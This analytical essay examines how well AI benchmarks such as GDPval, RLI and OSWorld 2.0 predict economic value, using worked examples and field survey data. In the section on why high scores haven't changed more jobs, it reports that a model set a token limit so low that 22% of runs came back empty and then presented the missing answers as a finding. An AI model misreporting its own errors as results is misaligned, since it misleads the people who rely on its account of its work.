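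A human-centred benchmark uses tasks chosen for how hard or easy people find them, rather than for the value of the results. FrontierMath is hard for nearly everyone, while BabyVision's picture tasks are meant to be easy. Such benchmarks are good for comparing models with people, but a task's difficulty for people is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model, and an even worse predictor of whether buyers will pay for it.

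In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts but lacked the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are still rather bad at it. His observation became known as Moravec's paradox, and it still partly holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, but it scored only 27.5% on HumanSightBench's counting questions.

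A similar mismatch appears in paid work. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models' success rates stay flat or rise slightly as the freelancers' hours increase, whereas in programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for models. Models still can't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

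The evidence for this flat line is limited because even the best model succeeded on only about 38 projects. If the 240 projects were divided into four equal groups by human time, each group would have nine or ten successes, and chance could change each count by about three. With so few successes, a mild decline could go unnoticed, though a steep one probably would not.

Hard tasks aren't necessarily valuable either. In an October 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI reported that the best models won more than nine in ten games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, on its basic setting. Six months earlier, the best models could barely beat the game. In the same newsletter, Epoch AI concluded that models could "not yet" do its own work. The price of an ability also depends on how scarce it is. Companies once employed rooms full of people to do calculations by hand, but since machines made calculation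 cheap, hardly anyone has paid extra for fast mental arithmetic.

### When human tests do predict value

Human tests can still be informative, because employers designed most jobs around what people can do.

A law firm can rely on an exam that tests only the scarce skills a job needs, because people who pass can usually also remember a client's name and notice that a page is missing. A model that passes may lack these common skills because its abilities may not rise together, which is also why an IQ score would mean little for it.

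Tests that people find easy cover some abilities that exams leave out. Job descriptions don't mention abilities that almost everyone has, such as finding a button on a screen, even when the job requires them. Systems that operate software, such as the smartphone agent *AppAgent*, need this ability too. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an agent can identify the right part of the screen and still fail because of a small error in position. A model's failure on a test that people find easy is therefore a reason to check whether the job depends on the ability tested.

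This argument gets weaker as companies change how the work is done. If a supplier sends invoices as structured data, the model doesn't have to read a scan, so its score on a scan-reading test no longer matters for that job.

### Four questions and a weak step

To judge whether an ability matters economically, a forecaster can ask four questions:

1. Does paid work need the ability?
2. Is it the step that limits the result?
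3. Can tools or redesigned work replace it?
4. Does improvement in it show up in finished output?

Accountants use arithmetic all day, but a model with a calculator would not produce more accounts if it could also add ten-digit numbers unaided. A forecaster who asked only whether the work requires arithmetic would therefore have overestimated how much GPT-3's errors on long sums mattered.

By contrast, AI models now make basic charts well enough that Epoch AI, which publishes charts, partly automates this step in its daily work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) removed a simple chart task from their tests in *We tried to automate Epoch* because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

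Suppose a job has four steps, and a model gets each of the first three right 95% of the time and the fourth right 40% of the time. If errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the model completes the job correctly 34% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40). Suppose also that a person needs an hour to do the job alone, 20 minutes to check the model's version, and a full hour to redo it if it is wrong.

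| Change to the model | Jobs that succeed | Average human time per job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 59 minutes |
| One strong step rises to 0.99 | 36% | 59 minutes |
| All three strong steps rise to 0.99 | 39% | 57 minutes |
| The weak step rises to 0.80 | 69% | 39 minutes |

At 34%, the model does most of the steps well and saves the company one minute per job. If its errors on one of the strong steps fell by four-fifths, a benchmark for that step would show the improvement, but the company would notice no benefit. Raising the success rate on the weak step to 0.80 saves 21 minutes.

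The company could also give the weak step to a person. If that person always gets it right, 86% of jobs succeed even if the model doesn't improve. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the step takes and how easily the work can be split between the person and the model.

An ability's value also changes as other abilities improve. Once the weak step is at 0.80, raising a strong step to 0.99 adds about 3 percentage points, twice as much as before. A ranking of abilities by economic value therefore applies to a particular job and generation of models.

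Answering these questions for a whole occupation requires a list of what people in it do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes such a list for AI research, with each task rated for automation. O*NET is the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation. Epoch criticizes forecasters for extrapolating trends in what is easy to measure, which may not be what limits the research.

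### Tests built from paid work

Several newer benchmarks are based on paid work. Models' scores vary widely between them, largely because the tasks and the criteria for success differ.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Time for a person | Rule for success | Recent top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations wrote them | 7 hours on average | At least as good as a professional's work | over 85% |
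| RLI | Freelancers had already sold the work | 29 hours on average | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 15.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long professional workflows on a computer | 1.6 hours (median) | Partial credit for the final result | 72.6% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch's staff do them regularly | not stated | Share of the employee standard met | 65% |

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. Experts compare the model's result with a professional's and pick the better one. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, including 14 points from ties, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell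 us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). If the latest top score counts ties in the same way, experts preferred the professional's work in fewer than 15% of comparisons.

GDPval results may overstate how much office work models can do, because the tasks come with all the information the model needs, apart from what it can find on the web. The model doesn't have to ask a client what they meant or find the current price list among four old ones. About 5% of the tasks are also easier in hindsight, such as one that asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025.

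A stronger model can also do worse on these tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the general index that Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes, but about 45 Elo points lower on its adaptation of GDPval. That gap means the older model should win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because its training and settings made it stop too early, not because it lacked the ability.

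RLI's tasks are more realistic in one respect, since clients paid an average of $600 for each project. But the organisers included only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so the index leans heavily towards design, video and audio. When it launched in late 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the figure had "barely moved" by mid-2026. Claude Fable 5 then reached 15.8%, so slow progress was again a poor basis for a forecast.

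Part of that rise came from improvements the Center for AI Safety made to the harness. Agents could now operate graphical programs, work for up to 24 hours, and revise their work after a second agent criticised it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% under similar conditions, so Fable 5's lead over them is better evidence of progress in the model than the overall rise is. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, because its tokens cost more, while the others had $50.

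If Fable 5 spent its whole $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average client paid the freelancer, and someone would still have to identify the acceptable ones. This is an upper limit, since many projects may have cost less. Prices also fall quickly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model beats Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. A similar saving on RLI, at the same success rate, would bring the cost of an acceptable result below $50 and make checking the work the main expense.

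Automated checking isn't yet reliable enough to remove that expense. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom alongside a crude 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D file would notice how crude it was, but an AI judge that can't use the software well may not inspect the file.

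*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether an agent can operate a computer through its graphical interface and carry information from one program to another. Its 108 workflows resemble professional work, but clients didn't commission them, so its link to economic value is weaker than RLI's. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a subset that needs no internet access. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. The score includes partial credit, so it doesn't show how many workflows the model finished, and partly finished work, such as an incomplete expense claim, can earn credit without being usable.

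Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of those standards on average, yet the work on every task would have needed revision or been unacceptable from a human employee. The remaining 35% may also be the hardest to meet, since models did well at coding and data analysis but worse at tasks that involve judgement.

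These 11 tasks don't measure the share of Epoch's work that models can do, partly because Epoch removed the chart task, which models had mastered. If Epoch keeps removing mastered tasks, the average could stay near 65% while staff hand models one task after another. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in November.

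### Evidence from outside the tests

Most available field data measure how much people use AI, not what they produce with it. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults in the United States, conducted with the polling company Ipsos. A fifth said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Analysing data was the most common such task, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7%.

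This is evidence that AI is replacing people on some tasks, but not that teams produce more. A manager who stops paying a contractor for data analysis would count as a yes even if the new analysis is worse or goes unused. The workers also judged for themselves how much the AI does.

Spending has the same limitation. Use of coding agents can grow much faster than results when the agents work on easy tasks, repeat failed attempts or write code that nobody keeps. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled roughly every month. Output that doubled monthly would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which is hard to imagine for finished research.

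Cybersecurity is one of the few fields where we have a count of completed work. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find such flaws by itself, and its partners were already using it to find and fix them. We would expect a rise like this when an ability that limited the work improves, though the timing doesn't prove that the model caused it.

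It is less clear whether people are safer as a result. Epoch's polls in June and September detected no increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Better defence may have offset better attacks, or neither may have had much effect yet. An improvement can affect what is produced, in this case disclosed flaws, without a visible change in what customers want, in this case safety.

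### Why high scores haven't changed more jobs

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in his newsletter Understanding AI, explains AI's modest effect on most professions with an idea from robotics called the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a training simulation and the world in which the robot has to work. A robot that the company Figure trained to walk in simulation could then walk in reality without further changes. Researchers had less success with hammering a nail. The floor is easy to simulate because it stays still, but a hammer twists and slips in the hand, and a robot can learn a technique that works only because the simulated forces are slightly wrong.

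Lee compares programming and mathematics to walking. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof as often as training requires, and the result is just as valid outside the training environment. Most other office jobs, Lee argues, involve people, who are almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore doubts that AI will overtake law or finance in 2027 as it did software engineering in 2026.

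The rise in GDPval scores seems to count against Lee's argument, since nobody has an exact simulation of social work or real estate. But GDPval includes only the parts of those jobs that turn one document into another. Lee can reply that these parts are easy to train on, and that models will do much worse when a client objects to the first draft. GDPval and RLI can't test that prediction, because each allows only one round of instructions.

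Some of Epoch's failures fit Lee's account less well. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models. The whole experiment took place on computers, so a developer could reproduce it exactly in training. The difficulty is more likely to be in rewarding good judgement than in simulating the world. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart is closer to Lee's idea, because whether a chart is clear depends on how readers react to it.

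A rival explanation is that models lack context. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* considers why its author still answers his own email. Replying to an email about a job requires knowing whether he wants the job and when he is free. Following up on a project requires knowing what he and a colleague discussed. If missing context is the main problem, access to calendars and meeting records should help immediately, with no change to the model.

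Hong and colleagues emphasise the quality threshold. Work that meets 65% of a standard still needs a person to find and fix each fault, so using the model saves little until it crosses the threshold. After that, people hand over the task. This matches the worked example, and it would make automation arrive in steps, one task at a time.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, puts more weight on obstacles outside the model. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, because deployment depends on more than capability. He makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. His view is easiest to test where a model already does acceptable work but companies don't use it. Epoch did adopt a model for its chart task, though this is only one small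 case.

These explanations can each be true of different jobs. The context explanation is strongest for email, and Epoch's tests directly support the quality threshold. Lee's explanation is plausible for work with clients, but it has less direct evidence because the tests leave out most interaction with clients.

### The four questions applied to the four abilities

In this table, "data" means a test or survey bears directly on the answer, and "judgement" means the answer is based on reasoning about jobs. None of the field data isolates the effect of any one of these abilities.

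| Ability | Does paid work need it? | Is it the limiting step? | Can tools or redesign replace it? | Does improvement reach finished output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Yes, nearly everywhere (judgement) | Sometimes (judgement from a few cases) | Partly (data from tests) | Unknown |
| Logical consistency | Yes, especially in records and contracts (judgement) | Probably seldom (judgement) | Often (judgement) | Unknown |
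| Multimodal reasoning | Yes, in design and screen-based work (data) | Often in design (data and judgement) | Partly (data from tests) | Probably in RLI; unknown in the field |
| Online learning | Yes, in continuing jobs (judgement) | Unclear | Partly, through notes (data from games) | Unknown |

Multimodal reasoning has the best evidence of mattering economically. RLI's clients paid for visual work, and Brand and Burnham cite models' weakness with images and other media as one reason for the low early scores. They also cite how long the projects took humans, which now looks like a poor explanation. Fable 5's projects look better than earlier models' and more of them pass. But vision is only part of the problem. In the launch results, Scale AI found that models could already create some work from scratch to a professional standard, but failed when a job required complex editing, tools and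 exact specifications.

Vision may no longer be the main limit on how well models do office work on a screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 76.9% and Astra 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a screen. Errors fell by about two-thirds, but on OSWorld 2.0, where the model has to complete the work, the shortfall from a perfect score fell by only a fifth. It would probably have fallen further if misplaced clicks had caused most of the lost credit. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests use different programs and the models differ in many other ways.

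Common sense is harder to separate from other abilities. Astra's mistake with the token limit looks like a lapse of common sense, because anyone should suspect the set-up when 22% of runs come back empty, but it could also reflect a lack of research experience. Either way, companies can reduce the damage from such mistakes. Telling models to check first whether a request was feasible helped them on SaliTrap, and having a second agent criticise RLI projects improved the results. Common sense is most likely to limit what models can do in jobs with unusual requests and no time for review.

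Logical consistency matters wherever one wrong figure can invalidate a document, but a model with perfectly consistent beliefs would add little to a business that already has controls against contradictions. For example, a template can fill in a contract's delivery date from the same record on page 2 and page 40, and accounting software can reject entries that don't balance. Companies introduced these controls because people make such mistakes too.

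Long reports without such controls are a more likely exception, although even there contradictions may not be the main fault. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best but fully solved only 3% of them. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A report with this kind of omission can be free of contradictions and still be wrong, because the missing fact would have contradicted it.

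The value of online learning depends on how long the job lasts. A freelancer who animates one advertisement may never work for that client again. But if an assistant makes the same mistake every week, and it takes up ten minutes of a colleague's time each time, the colleague loses nearly nine hours a year. GDPval and RLI don't measure whether a model avoids repeating mistakes, because every task starts afresh. In EBR-bench, newer models did improve by keeping notes, so companies may be able to buy much of this ability as part of a harness, at least where the lessons are easy to write down.
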